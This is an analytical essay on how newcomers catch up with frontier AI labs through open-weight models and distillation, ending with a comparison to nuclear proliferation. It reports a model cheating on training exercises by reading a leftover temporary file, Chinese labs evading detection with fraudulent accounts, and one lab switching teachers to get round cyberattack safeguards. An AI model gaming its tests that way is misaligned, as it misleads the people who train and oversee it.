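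Weights also don't include a record of what their developer tried and abandoned, so Cursor had to learn some of this for itself. While training Composer 2.5, Cursor found the model cheating on exercises where it had to rewrite a deleted piece of a program. In one case the model recovered the missing information from a leftover temporary file. Cursor needed monitoring tools to catch this, and what it learned will be useful with any base model.

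The biggest thing open weights don't give a newcomer is the compute to train the next generation of models. Cursor got that compute by working with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, whose Colossus 2 data centre has the capacity of a million H100s, and Musk's company then bought Cursor. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that by July 2026 SpaceXAI was releasing Grok 4.5, which it had trained with Cursor. Open weights had helped Cursor become good at training models, but the result was to strengthen an existing competitor, and the number of firms near the frontier stayed the same.

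### Which American companies build on Chinese models?

Cursor and Cognition are among many American companies that use Chinese models. In July 2026, when American laboratories were accusing Chinese ones of copying, Hsiao (2026) noted in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that the borrowing went both ways. Airbnb, for example, has used Qwen for customer service (Fortune, 2026).

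Two more cases followed in August. Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, reports that the legal technology firm Harvey trained a model on top of Kimi K3, and that Harvey's model beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at complex legal tasks. Harvey had previously relied on customised models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Thomson Reuters, which had used Claude to review documents, adapted Qwen for that work.

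All these companies wanted a cheaper or better tool for a particular job. They take revenue from the incumbents, but only Cursor has announced a plan to train a frontier model.

### Why give a model away, and why stop?

A follower has less to lose than a leader by publishing its model's weights. Few customers would pay a premium for the fifth-best model, and many foreign companies hesitate to send their data to a Chinese service. Letting them run the model on their own machines largely removes that concern about data. Once they have built products on it, they are more likely to use the next version. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises the US Congress on China, warns that American companies could lose the worldwide user base this way, and with it the power to set technical standards.

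Publishing a model's weights also puts pressure on the leader's prices, because any hosting company can offer the model and compete on price. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes investors' resulting fear that models will become interchangeable, which would be disastrous for the leaders' profit margins. Openness may also help with recruitment, since researchers like outsiders to see their work.

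These reasons weaken as a follower improves. A company with the best model in the world could charge for it, and publishing the weights would give it to competitors. Moonshot has already started to restrict commercial use. K3's licence requires a business that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million a year to make a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use (Willison, 2026). Moonshot has sought up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google would earn from hosting K3. Interconnected, a newsletter on technology and China, links the restrictions to the cost of training such a large model and to Moonshot's plans to sell shares to the public.

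The record since the start of 2025 shows movement in both directions.

| Developer | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Published R1 | Raised prices in August; registered in October to release models openly and license them abroad |
| Moonshot | Published Kimi K2 | Published K3 under a stricter licence |
| Z.ai | Published GLM-4.5 | Published GLM-5, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 |
| OpenAI | Published gpt-oss but kept its best models closed | Kept its best models closed |
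| Meta | Moved towards closed development | Kept Muse Spark closed, then published an open model by late August |
| Thinking Machines | Released no model of its own | Published Inkling |

Governments may end some of these releases. In May 2026 a group of Chinese legal scholars recommended keeping the most powerful systems inside China or unreleased (Quartz, 2026). On October 16 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls would apply to deploying models abroad if they contain restricted technology, but not to access through websites and apps. Foreign customers could therefore keep using a Chinese model that foreign developers could no longer build on.

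So far Beijing has been fairly permissive. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), the proposal includes simplified licensing for open-source exports, and DeepSeek and MiniMax completed their registration within a week. Webster (2026) notes that releases have continued even though observers have predicted a Chinese clampdown ever since R1, and that Xi Jinping publicly encouraged open source in July. The US government also decided against banning open models after debating it that summer, according to Mozilla.

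### Do free models bring in competitors or put them off?

The developer of a closed model can shut down a customer's account, but nobody can withdraw copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, as *Media Monitor* (2026) explains in its summary of the debate. Even China's proposed controls would exempt technology that is already public. Every open-weight release therefore sets a minimum level from which any later newcomer can start.

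That minimum loses value as the frontier advances, but keeps its value if the leaders have agreed to stop advancing. Open weights are therefore most useful to a newcomer under such an agreement, since an outsider that hadn't signed it could start from the latest open-weight model.

But free models also make it less profitable to build one's own. Suppose Quill can train a general model for $50 million and expects $80 million in revenue from it. Then another company releases an equally good model for free. Customers will pay Quill only for what it adds, such as knowledge of their industry, so its expected revenue falls to $25 million. Training from scratch would lose $25 million, while adapting the free model for $10 million would make a profit of $15 million. Quill therefore adapts the free model and never learns to pre-train one.

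Cognition's experience shows how quickly the reward can shrink. It launched SWE-1.7 on July 8, and eight days later Moonshot announced Kimi K3. K3 scored 58.2 on Cognition's own programming benchmark, compared with 54.6 for SWE-1.7, according to Cognition's *Kimi K3 is now available in Devin*. Character.AI's switch to open models also fits the argument, although the company had just lost its founders and might have stopped training its own models anyway.

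Several well-funded companies have trained their own models anyway. Microsoft AI (2026) pre-trained MAI-Thinking-1 without any text generated by language models. Thinking Machines pre-trained Inkling on 45 trillion tokens, although Raschka notes that the next stage of its training began with examples written by open models, including Kimi K2.5. Inkling is free, and Thinking Machines earns money from a service for adapting it, a plan that doesn't require customers to pay for the model.

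Nolan also cites an economist at the payments company Ramp, who found in its spending data that open models had not yet reduced what businesses spend on OpenAI or Anthropic. But in the same data, only 11.4% of business spending on Anthropic's models went to Fable 5, its best model at the time. This is a risk for incumbents because the rest went to weaker models, which free ones can match sooner.

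In these few cases, free models seem to discourage companies from training a model that only matches the previous generation, but they do little to deter companies that can afford to aim for the frontier. That would leave fewer mid-sized developers and many more adapters, and the course of the race would then depend on how many adapters follow Cursor into large-scale pre-training. Counting new models won't show whether free models have this effect, because a company may have committed to a training run long before the free model appeared. A more informative approach would track firms that had the money to pre-train and record what each decided after a major release and why.

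A Chinese clampdown on open-weight releases would help test whether free models help or hinder newcomers. If foreign companies that had relied on Kimi and Qwen began pre-training their own models, that would suggest the free ones had discouraged them from doing so earlier. If they went back to paying for access to Claude or GPT, they had probably been developing models only because they could download free ones.

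## How much does distillation narrow the gap?

Even if China stopped its companies from publishing weights, a newcomer could still train its own model on the output of any model whose answers it can buy. American companies say that Chinese companies have done this on an enormous scale, but it is much less clear how much of China's progress this explains.

### From answers to a trained model

Suppose Quill wants its model to get better at repairing software. It collects perhaps 50,000 faulty programs as prompts, sends them to a stronger model, the teacher, and saves the answers, ideally with the reasoning that led to them. Then it filters the answers, which is easy here because Quill can run each repaired program and throw out those that still fail. It trains its own model, the student, to reproduce the remaining answers token by token. Developers call this step supervised fine-tuning, and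 they often follow it with reinforcement learning on fresh problems.

A teacher can also help without supplying answers to copy. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes developers using a stronger model to clean their training data or to grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. Some tasks, such as converting a large program into another programming language without losing any features, require a capable model to grade them.

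At each position in a text, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In the original form of distillation, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. Let $p$ be the teacher's probability and $q$ the student's, with $x$ the prompt and $y_{<t}$ the text before position $t$. Training then minimises

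$$L_{\text{probabilities}} = -\sum_t \sum_v p(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log q(v \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $v$ runs over the whole vocabulary. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the Olmo 3 model, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that companies selling access to closed models don't reveal enough information for this. Their customers get only text, so they have to minimise

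$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_t \log q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_t$ is the token the teacher actually wrote.

Suppose the teacher gives "rose" a probability of 60%, "climbed" 30% and "fell" 10%. A single training example with these probabilities shows that the first two words both fit and the third probably doesn't. If the student trains on text alone, the example contains only one word, perhaps "rose", and nothing about the other two. Quill would have to sample that position about 100 times to estimate the 60% to within roughly five percentage points. Over many examples, the two losses push the student in the same direction on average, but training on text is much noisier.

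### What the experiments found

Early results were discouraging. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) trained open models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of these models' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But targeted tests of knowledge and problem-solving found that the models had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training answers covered heavily. The models copied ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but often got the facts wrong. Starting from a better base model helped more than training on more of ChatGPT's answers.

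Reasoning models made distillation more useful, probably because their output shows how to work through a problem as well as how to present the result. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper that accompanied the model, describes how DeepSeek used R1 to produce about 800,000 examples and trained six smaller open models on them, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. To compare the two methods at the same size, DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning directly to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model for more than 10,000 steps.

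| Model | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | PhD-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| 32-billion-parameter Qwen, distilled from R1 | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| 32-billion-parameter Qwen, direct reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |

Distillation performed much better, but the distilled model still scored below R1 on every test. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is the economical choice for small models, but that going beyond current limits may require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. The 800,000 examples were ordinary text, so an outsider who could see R1's reasoning could have used the same method.

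*s1: Simple test-time scaling* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) showed that distillation can work with few examples. From a pool of about 59,000 questions, the team picked 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety, and paired them with reasoning from a Google Gemini model. Training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on them took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, which would cost about $14 at $2 per chip-hour. The student solved 17 of the 30 AIME problems, compared with 8 before training and 18 for the Gemini teacher. Two of the 17 came from making the student think longer during the test. A student trained on 1,000 questions chosen at random solved only 11, and one trained on the whole pool solved 16.

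A thousand examples can't contain much mathematics. The most likely explanation is that Qwen learned most of what it needed in pre-training and the examples taught it to use that knowledge. The $14 therefore leaves out what Alibaba spent on pre-training, which was nearly all of the cost.

Experiments confirm that the choice of teacher matters, and that a poor choice may not improve the student. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) trained models with fewer than a billion parameters to summarise and label articles. A reasoning teacher raised the student's summary score by 18.7 points over the untrained model, to 75.1. An ordinary teacher of the same size raised it by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. But on a set of 22 short articles, the reasoning teacher's students scored 55 for faithfulness, against 74 for the students of ordinary teachers. In *Revisiting the Capacity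 Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026), some students did worse at a task after distillation than before. A much stronger teacher usually produced a better student, but not on the tasks where distillation barely worked.

All these student models are far smaller than Kimi K3. According to CNAS, measuring the effect at full scale would require training a large Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. That would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and outsiders have neither the base model nor the data. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic says its own research found large gains from fewer exchanges than Chinese firms have collected, including gains in dangerous biological and cyber capabilities that the exchanges barely touched on. Such gains would go well beyond what Gudibande and colleagues saw in 2023,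 but the publication gives no figures for them, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in stricter controls.

### How much have Chinese firms collected?

In February 2026 Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It broke down the exchanges by firm but not the accounts, except to report that Moonshot had used hundreds. In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of collecting nearly 29 million more exchanges through 25,000 accounts, according to Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026). By September the counts were much larger.

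| Firm | Exchanges reported in February or June | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million (April 22 to June 5) | 151 million (May to July) |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count given |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Z.ai | none | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | none | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

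The columns can't be added together because the two periods for Alibaba overlap. Not every exchange became a training example, either. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already distilled. According to Anthropic, Moonshot also passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the replies to them as Kimi's.

SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from another American think tank, gives a total of at least 44.8 million exchanges and about 49,000 accounts. This total is far below the September figures because it includes only the February and June disclosures. SCSP cautions that these are one company's allegations and that nobody has independently verified the counts.

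Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Lambert estimated that the February figures amounted to 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to noticeably improve the later stages of a model's training. For comparison, the Olmo 3 team used about 20 billion tokens for supervised fine-tuning, and CNAS cites an Epoch AI estimate of 6.4 billion for R1. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have come to under 4 billion tokens, and Lambert expected them to have a negligible effect on its next model. At the same rate, DeepSeek's two weeks in July would come to 120 to 300 billion tokens, so his expectation of a negligible effect no longer holds, though much of that text may have been customers' material not worth training on.

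Reuters found evidence that doesn't depend on Anthropic by reviewing more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and official documents. The findings appear in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described choosing about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turning them into 10,750 examples in two languages to train a Qwen model. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers wrote about using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in other languages. Government documents encourage distillation as a way to spread AI through manufacturing, but they don't tell companies to use American models. The review shows that distillation is common and openly discussed, though it can't confirm the size of the campaigns against Claude.

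### What the accused reply

None of the three Chinese labs that Anthropic accused of distilling Claude had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared in February. In September, China's commerce ministry dismissed as groundless claims by three American security agencies that six Chinese companies had been distilling American models since 2024. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes a spokesperson who described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use. Beijing had made a similar charge against American firms in July, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026).

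The ministry is right that distillation is common. Thinking Machines, for example, trained its Inkling model partly on Kimi's outputs. But Moonshot had published Kimi's weights, whereas Anthropic's terms forbid customers to train competing models without permission. Anthropic also got little sympathy at first. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, mentions Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. He adds that commentators quickly pointed to other complaints about its data collection, such as a case over scraping Reddit.

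### Do the leading Chinese labs depend on it?

A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed. US security agencies described it as the core of Chinese companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. But two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms and data.

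The dispute over Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to settle how much distillation narrows the gap. In July the White House's science adviser said that Moonshot had built a platform to copy Anthropic's Fable. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported researchers' complaints that nobody had produced evidence. Anthropic's September report supports the charge that Moonshot trained on Claude, but it describes campaigns against the older Opus models. Fable 5 had been out for only about a month when Moonshot announced K3, so Moonshot had little time to use Fable's answers for more than the last stages of training.

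The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that K3 is close to the frontier on popular benchmarks but well behind in mathematics and cyberattacks. One might expect this pattern from distillation, if K3 had learned selected skills from a teacher model. CNAS considers this kind of argument inconclusive, because a company short of chips would produce the same pattern if it concentrated on the most profitable skills.

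The history of the gap doesn't show how much distillation narrows it, either. On SCSP's approximate reading of Epoch AI's index, the American lead shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by November. The lead widened while distillation campaigns were growing, which might suggest that the volume of distillation doesn't drive the gap. But some distillation had started by 2024, when nobody was publishing counts, and the leaders were speeding up in 2025.

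*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, makes the best technical case against dependence on a teacher model. It argues that copied reasoning mostly gives a model a starting point, and that the large gains come afterwards from reinforcement learning on the student's own attempts. No teacher can supply those attempts. Copied reasoning isn't essential even as a starting point. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a version of R1, by reinforcement learning alone, and although the model was slightly erratic, its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The same approach reached only 47.0% with the smaller Qwen model, which suggests that a lab with a strong base model of its own needs a teacher much less than a small developer does.

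Chinese labs would still need other data to replace what they now get from Claude. American labs pay companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor to have experts write out solutions. China has no comparable industry, and CNAS takes this as a sign that Chinese labs depend on distillation. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* starts from the same fact and concludes that losing access would be a temporary setback, since a data industry is much easier to build than an advanced chip industry. That seems right over a few years, though we can infer little from it about the next few months.

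Anthropic has accused Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it has seen, and Xiaomi of a smaller one. These accusations count against Interconnected's earlier claim that independent labs need distillation most because labs inside large companies have plenty of their own data. CNAS says distillation would be a remarkable strategic error for these firms if it weren't helping them. But distillation costs so little that even a modest gain would justify it.

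Ending distillation would slow Chinese progress without stopping it, according to *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026). That may be the most defensible estimate for now, but nobody has shown how many months the delay would last.

### Can the student overtake the teacher?

Pure imitation is limited to copying the teacher, because the first loss above is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Copying also takes time. Suppose Northgate releases a model in January and Quill needs four months to collect answers, train on them and test the result. If the frontier rises by 14 points a year, it will have risen by almost 5 points by the time Quill matches the January model in May. Quill would have to gain those points on its own to catch up.

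Then Northgate releases another model and Quill can start again, so distillation is an effective way to keep a follower in the race. When Anthropic released a new Claude during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. But the Shanghai researchers who distilled o1 warned that developers who relied too heavily on the method would end up waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

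However, developers rarely stop at pure imitation, and several additions can take a student past its teacher. One is filtering. Suppose a teacher solves a certain kind of problem in 30% of its attempts, and Quill can check the answers. If it asks for eight attempts at each problem and the attempts are independent, it will get at least one correct solution for

$$1 - 0.7^8 \approx 94\%$$

of the problems. A student trained on those solutions could become more reliable than the teacher. In practice the gain is smaller, because a teacher tends to repeat its mistakes, and filtering can't produce a solution that the teacher never finds.

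A student model can also learn programming from one teacher and mathematics from another. It may then be better overall than either, without beating the best teacher in any single subject. Reinforcement learning does not limit the student to its teachers' level, provided that the student sometimes succeeds and there is a way to recognise when it does. Where no automatic check exists, a stronger model can grade the answers, and recognising a good solution is often easier than writing one.

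The teacher may not have to be stronger than the student. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) paired a student of 1.7 billion parameters with 24 teachers during pre-training. Better teachers generally helped more, but some teachers that were smaller than the student or had trained on less text still improved it when the training gave the right weight to their output probabilities. The method requires those probabilities, so a newcomer could use it with an open-weight teacher but not with Claude.

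Distilled models have sometimes outperformed the models they were distilled from. Lambert recalls a period when Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet model was ahead of the larger Opus, and he attributes this largely to Anthropic having distilled Sonnet well from Opus. A White House memorandum of April 2026 stated that unauthorised copies don't reach the original's full performance. The next day, Lebovic (2026) countered in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that Z.ai's GLM 5.1, allegedly distilled from Claude Opus 4.6, had beaten Opus 4.6 on a security evaluation.

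One evaluation is a narrow basis for a general claim. By then Anthropic had also given selected users Mythos Preview, which was far better than Opus 4.6 at cyberattacks, so a model distilled from Opus 4.6 could outperform it and still be behind Anthropic.

To take the lead, a follower would have to improve on what it copied by more than the leader improved in the same months. The leader can also filter answers and run reinforcement learning, with more compute and with unreleased models as teachers. A follower's best chance would be to find a training method the leader had missed, and distillation could help by sparing it the work of catching up first. A follower could also overtake a leader that had slowed down.

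### What can the leaders do about it?

Anthropic uses software to look for signs of distillation, such as thousands of similar prompts aimed at one skill. It blocks suspicious requests, bans the accounts and shares what it learns with other companies. But when a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud service, Amazon handles the request and promises not to share its contents with Anthropic. CNAS points out that each company therefore sees only part of a campaign that runs across several services. Closer monitoring would weaken a privacy promise that business customers value.

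Identity checks also burden honest customers. In February Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because distillers had exploited these most often. Many of the customers who now have to prove their identity will be students and small companies.

Developers can also make a model's answers less useful for distillation. Google stopped showing users Gemini's full reasoning, and Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning. This deprives distillers of the most useful training text, but it also makes it harder for customers to see how a model reached its answer. Hiding the reasoning hinders academic research too. The s1 team, for example, could not have built its 1,000 examples without Gemini's visible reasoning.

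Keeping a model private is the surest protection against distillation, and Anthropic has seen no attempts to distill its restricted Mythos models. But Interconnects argues that no leading lab will soon stop selling access to outside developers, because the business is too important. That revenue helps pay for the next training run, so a leader that gave it up to slow its followers might slow itself more than it slowed them.

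The US government has so far mostly promised to act. In April, a White House memorandum outlined plans to help American companies and penalize foreign distillers, and a House committee approved a bill to identify and punish them. Uren (2026) doubted in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* that the plan would frighten Chinese labs. In July, the Treasury secretary threatened sanctions. Fedasiuk supports sanctions for industrial-scale fraud but considers a ban on distillation unenforceable, because any legitimate customer can save a model's answers and train on them. A broad ban would also hurt American developers who distill open models. China has said it will retaliate if the United States uses distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

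There is little evidence on how well any of this works. The reported counts rose steeply between February and September, but Anthropic was also getting better at detection, so the rise could reflect more distillation, Anthropic catching more of it, or both. After Anthropic banned one large group of accounts linked to Alibaba, the traffic soon resumed through other accounts.

Z.ai provides the clearest example. Before releasing GLM-5.3, it tried to distill hacking skills from Fable, Anthropic's best model, whose safeguards restrict help with cyberattacks. According to Anthropic, these safeguards made the attempt fail, and Z.ai's staff switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because they judged the protections there to be weaker. Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that Anthropic warned that GLM-5.3 rivaled Claude Mythos in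 hacking ability.

Safeguards may have had more effect since then, as they reportedly helped delay GLM-5.5. But the new American chip rules arrived in the same month, so it will be hard to tell how much of any further delay the safeguards caused.

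## Why did fewer states acquire nuclear weapons than predicted?

The United States is trying to hold back Chinese AI developers by restricting their access to chips and blocking distillation. It has tried to limit the spread of nuclear weapons since 1945, and fewer states have acquired them than most experts predicted. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that there could be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Only ten states have ever built the weapons, including Israel, which has never admitted it, and nine still have them.

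### From one nuclear state to ten

The American monopoly began with the first test in July 1945 and lasted four years.

| State | First test or weapon | Where the knowledge came from |
|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | Own research, with British, Canadian and refugee scientists |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | Own research and espionage |
| Britain | October 1952 | Wartime work on the American project, then own research |
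| France | February 1960 | Mostly own research |
| China | October 1964 | Soviet help until 1960, then own research |
| Israel | About 1967, undeclared | French help and own research |
| India | May 1974, with weapons tests in 1998 | Own research, using a reactor that Canada supplied for peaceful purposes |
| South Africa | About 1980, undeclared | Mostly own research |
| Pakistan | 1980s, with tests in 1998 | Designs taken from the Netherlands, purchases in Europe, Chinese help |
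| North Korea | October 2006 | Soviet training and own research, later Pakistani technology |

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the American bomb, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of it, and the first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy. The Soviets still took until 1949 to build it, because they also had to find uranium and build the plants that turn it into bomb material. Britain had sent some of its best physicists to the American project. When Congress barred further sharing in 1946, Britain started its own programme with what those physicists remembered and tested a bomb in 1952.

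The Soviet Union withdrew its advisers from China in 1960, halfway through China's effort to build a bomb, and China lost its outside help. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf 2009), a survey of sixty years of nuclear forecasts, recounts that American intelligence expected this to delay a Chinese test, perhaps by several years beyond 1963. China tested in October 1964. Its bomb used highly enriched uranium, although the American forecasts had all assumed plutonium and the CIA had not expected China to have the uranium before 1966. Outsiders are similarly uncertain today about Chinese AI companies that use American help.

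South Africa is the only state to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. It had six when F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989. Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola, the Cold War was ending, and the weapons had become an obstacle to ending the country's isolation. De Klerk ordered engineers to dismantle them and told the public only in 1993. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also gave up nuclear weapons in the 1990s, but they had inherited theirs from the Soviet Union.

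The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States, Britain seven years after, China nineteen and North Korea sixty-one. These figures measure the lag in reaching a fixed level of capability, a working atomic bomb. By the time China reached that level, the United States and the Soviet Union had hydrogen bombs and intercontinental missiles to carry them.

### How the forecasts fared

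American forecasters at first underestimated how quickly the Soviet Union could build a nuclear bomb. In 1946 they expected one between 1950 and 1953. In 1948 they put the earliest possible date at mid-1950 and the most probable date at mid-1953. A report repeated that forecast in August 1949, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb five days later, most of a year before the earliest possible date in the forecast.

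After that, most forecasts instead overestimated how far nuclear weapons would spread. In February 1963 Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, told Kennedy that at least eight more states might have nuclear weapons within ten years. He thought many others might follow because the cost of producing the weapons would fall by a factor of two to five. Kennedy gave his public warning a month later.

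| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| US intelligence, 1957 | Canada, France and Sweden could build bombs within ten years | France did |
| National Planning Association, 1960 | Twelve countries could each make a few bombs within five years | France and China did |
| McNamara, 1963 | China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel might have bombs within ten years | China and Israel did; India and South Africa took longer |
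| Leonard Beaton, 1966 | Eight more states could join between 1975 and 1985 | Of the eight he named, South Africa did, and Pakistan at about the end of the period |
| CIA, 1975 | Ten more states had both the potential and the incentive | Pakistan and South Africa did |

Several of these forecasts were about what states could do, so a state that never built a bomb doesn't prove them wrong. But readers easily took them as forecasts of what states would do, and some experts saw little difference. In 1960 Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote that no country had yet resisted building a bomb once it was able to. Canada had already resisted by then, since Beaton and John Maddox, writing in 1962, dated its ability to build one to 1957.

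Yusuf thinks the forecasters put too much weight on technology and too little on intent. In terms of the entry rule, McNamara's argument about falling costs concerned $C$, the cost of catching up, but a lower cost brings in only states that have some use for the weapon. His memorandum also considered motivation, rating China's as high, Israel's and the United Arab Republic's (Egypt's) as moderate to high, West Germany's as moderate, and everyone else's as low or unclear. Kennedy's warning left these ratings out. A warning based on the top two ratings would have named three new nuclear states, two of which went on to build the bomb.

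Pelopidas (2011) argues in *Oracles of Proliferation* that American experts and officials shared a "proliferation paradigm", a view of nuclear history that limited the policies they could imagine. The forecasts may also have helped to prevent what they predicted, because governments that expected 25 nuclear powers had good reason to negotiate a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. They did so within five years of Kennedy's speech, but nobody knows how many states would have built the bomb without the treaty.

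### Did the technical barrier fall?

Building a nuclear weapon became much easier, and lack of knowledge was the first barrier to fall. In the spring of 1964, before China's first nuclear test, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California began the Nth Country Experiment, in which it asked a few young physicists to design a bomb using only public information. The National Security Archive, which has published the declassified records, reports that they produced a "credible" design in three years. The laboratory concluded that a government with limited resources could also produce such a design.

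The experiment covered only design. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) identifies producing the fissile material, either plutonium or enriched uranium, as the most difficult step in making a nuclear weapon. The first enrichment plants were enormous and used a great deal of electricity, so few countries could afford one and none could easily hide one. The gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning machine that separates the useful form of uranium from the rest, made enrichment possible in a much smaller plant.

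Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, worked for a Dutch company involved in centrifuge development in the early 1970s and took designs home. Pakistan built its enrichment programme on them, buying many of the parts from European companies. Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The network's exposure in 2003 and 2004 showed that a follower could become a supplier, which controls aimed at a few advanced countries were not designed for. But Libya, which had the money, the designs and parts for thousands of centrifuges, never came close to a bomb because it had too few people who could make the machines work.

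Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, concludes that nearly all states could build a basic centrifuge of the 1960s type without materials that export controls can cover or foreign help of the kind A. Q. Khan supplied. Kemp bases this on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on once-secret British and American studies. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that he counted 14 countries that succeeded with very modest technical and human resources. The centrifuge had hardly changed, while ordinary industry had improved almost everywhere. Kemp also told MIT News that today's controls would not have stopped the centrifuge programmes of the past.

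This is another example of the access effect, since a fixed level of capability came within reach of more and more states. However, a country that can build a centrifuge is still some way from having a bomb. Sagan's *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* shows that journalists, diplomats and scholars have exaggerated how many states could make one quickly, in part because they misread reports from international inspectors. Political scientists have also often used misleading indicators to measure this ability. Even so, if Kemp is roughly right about the technology, it can't explain why the number of nuclear states has stayed so low.

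### What the statistics can explain

Political scientists have tried to find out which states seek the bomb by comparing countries year by year. Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, divided the path to the bomb into three stages, usually called exploring the option, pursuing a weapon and acquiring one. They mainly used hazard models, which estimate the chance that a state will take a step in a given year if it hasn't already. A common version is

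$$h(t) = h_0(t)\,e^{\beta x},$$

where $h_0(t)$ is the baseline chance, $x$ is some feature of the state and $\beta$ is the strength of its effect. If $x$ is 1 for a state with a dangerous rival and 0 for others, a $\beta$ of 0.7 means that having such a rival doubles the yearly chance.

Singh and Way found that nuclear proliferation was strongly associated with economic development and external threats, and also associated with weak ties to the world economy and the lack of a great power's protection. Jo and Gartzke (2007), in *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, analysed separately whether a state had a weapons programme and whether it had weapons. Security threats mattered for both. Technical ability helped to explain which states started programmes, while economic strength and domestic politics helped to explain which ended up with weapons. Way and Weeks (2012) argue that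 dictators who rule largely on their own have stronger motives to seek the bomb, including staying in power, and fewer people who can stop them.

Much of the later debate concerns the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. Jo and Gartzke found that members were less likely to start weapons programmes. A review from the Washington think tank CSIS counts 13 statistical studies of the treaty. Six linked it to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

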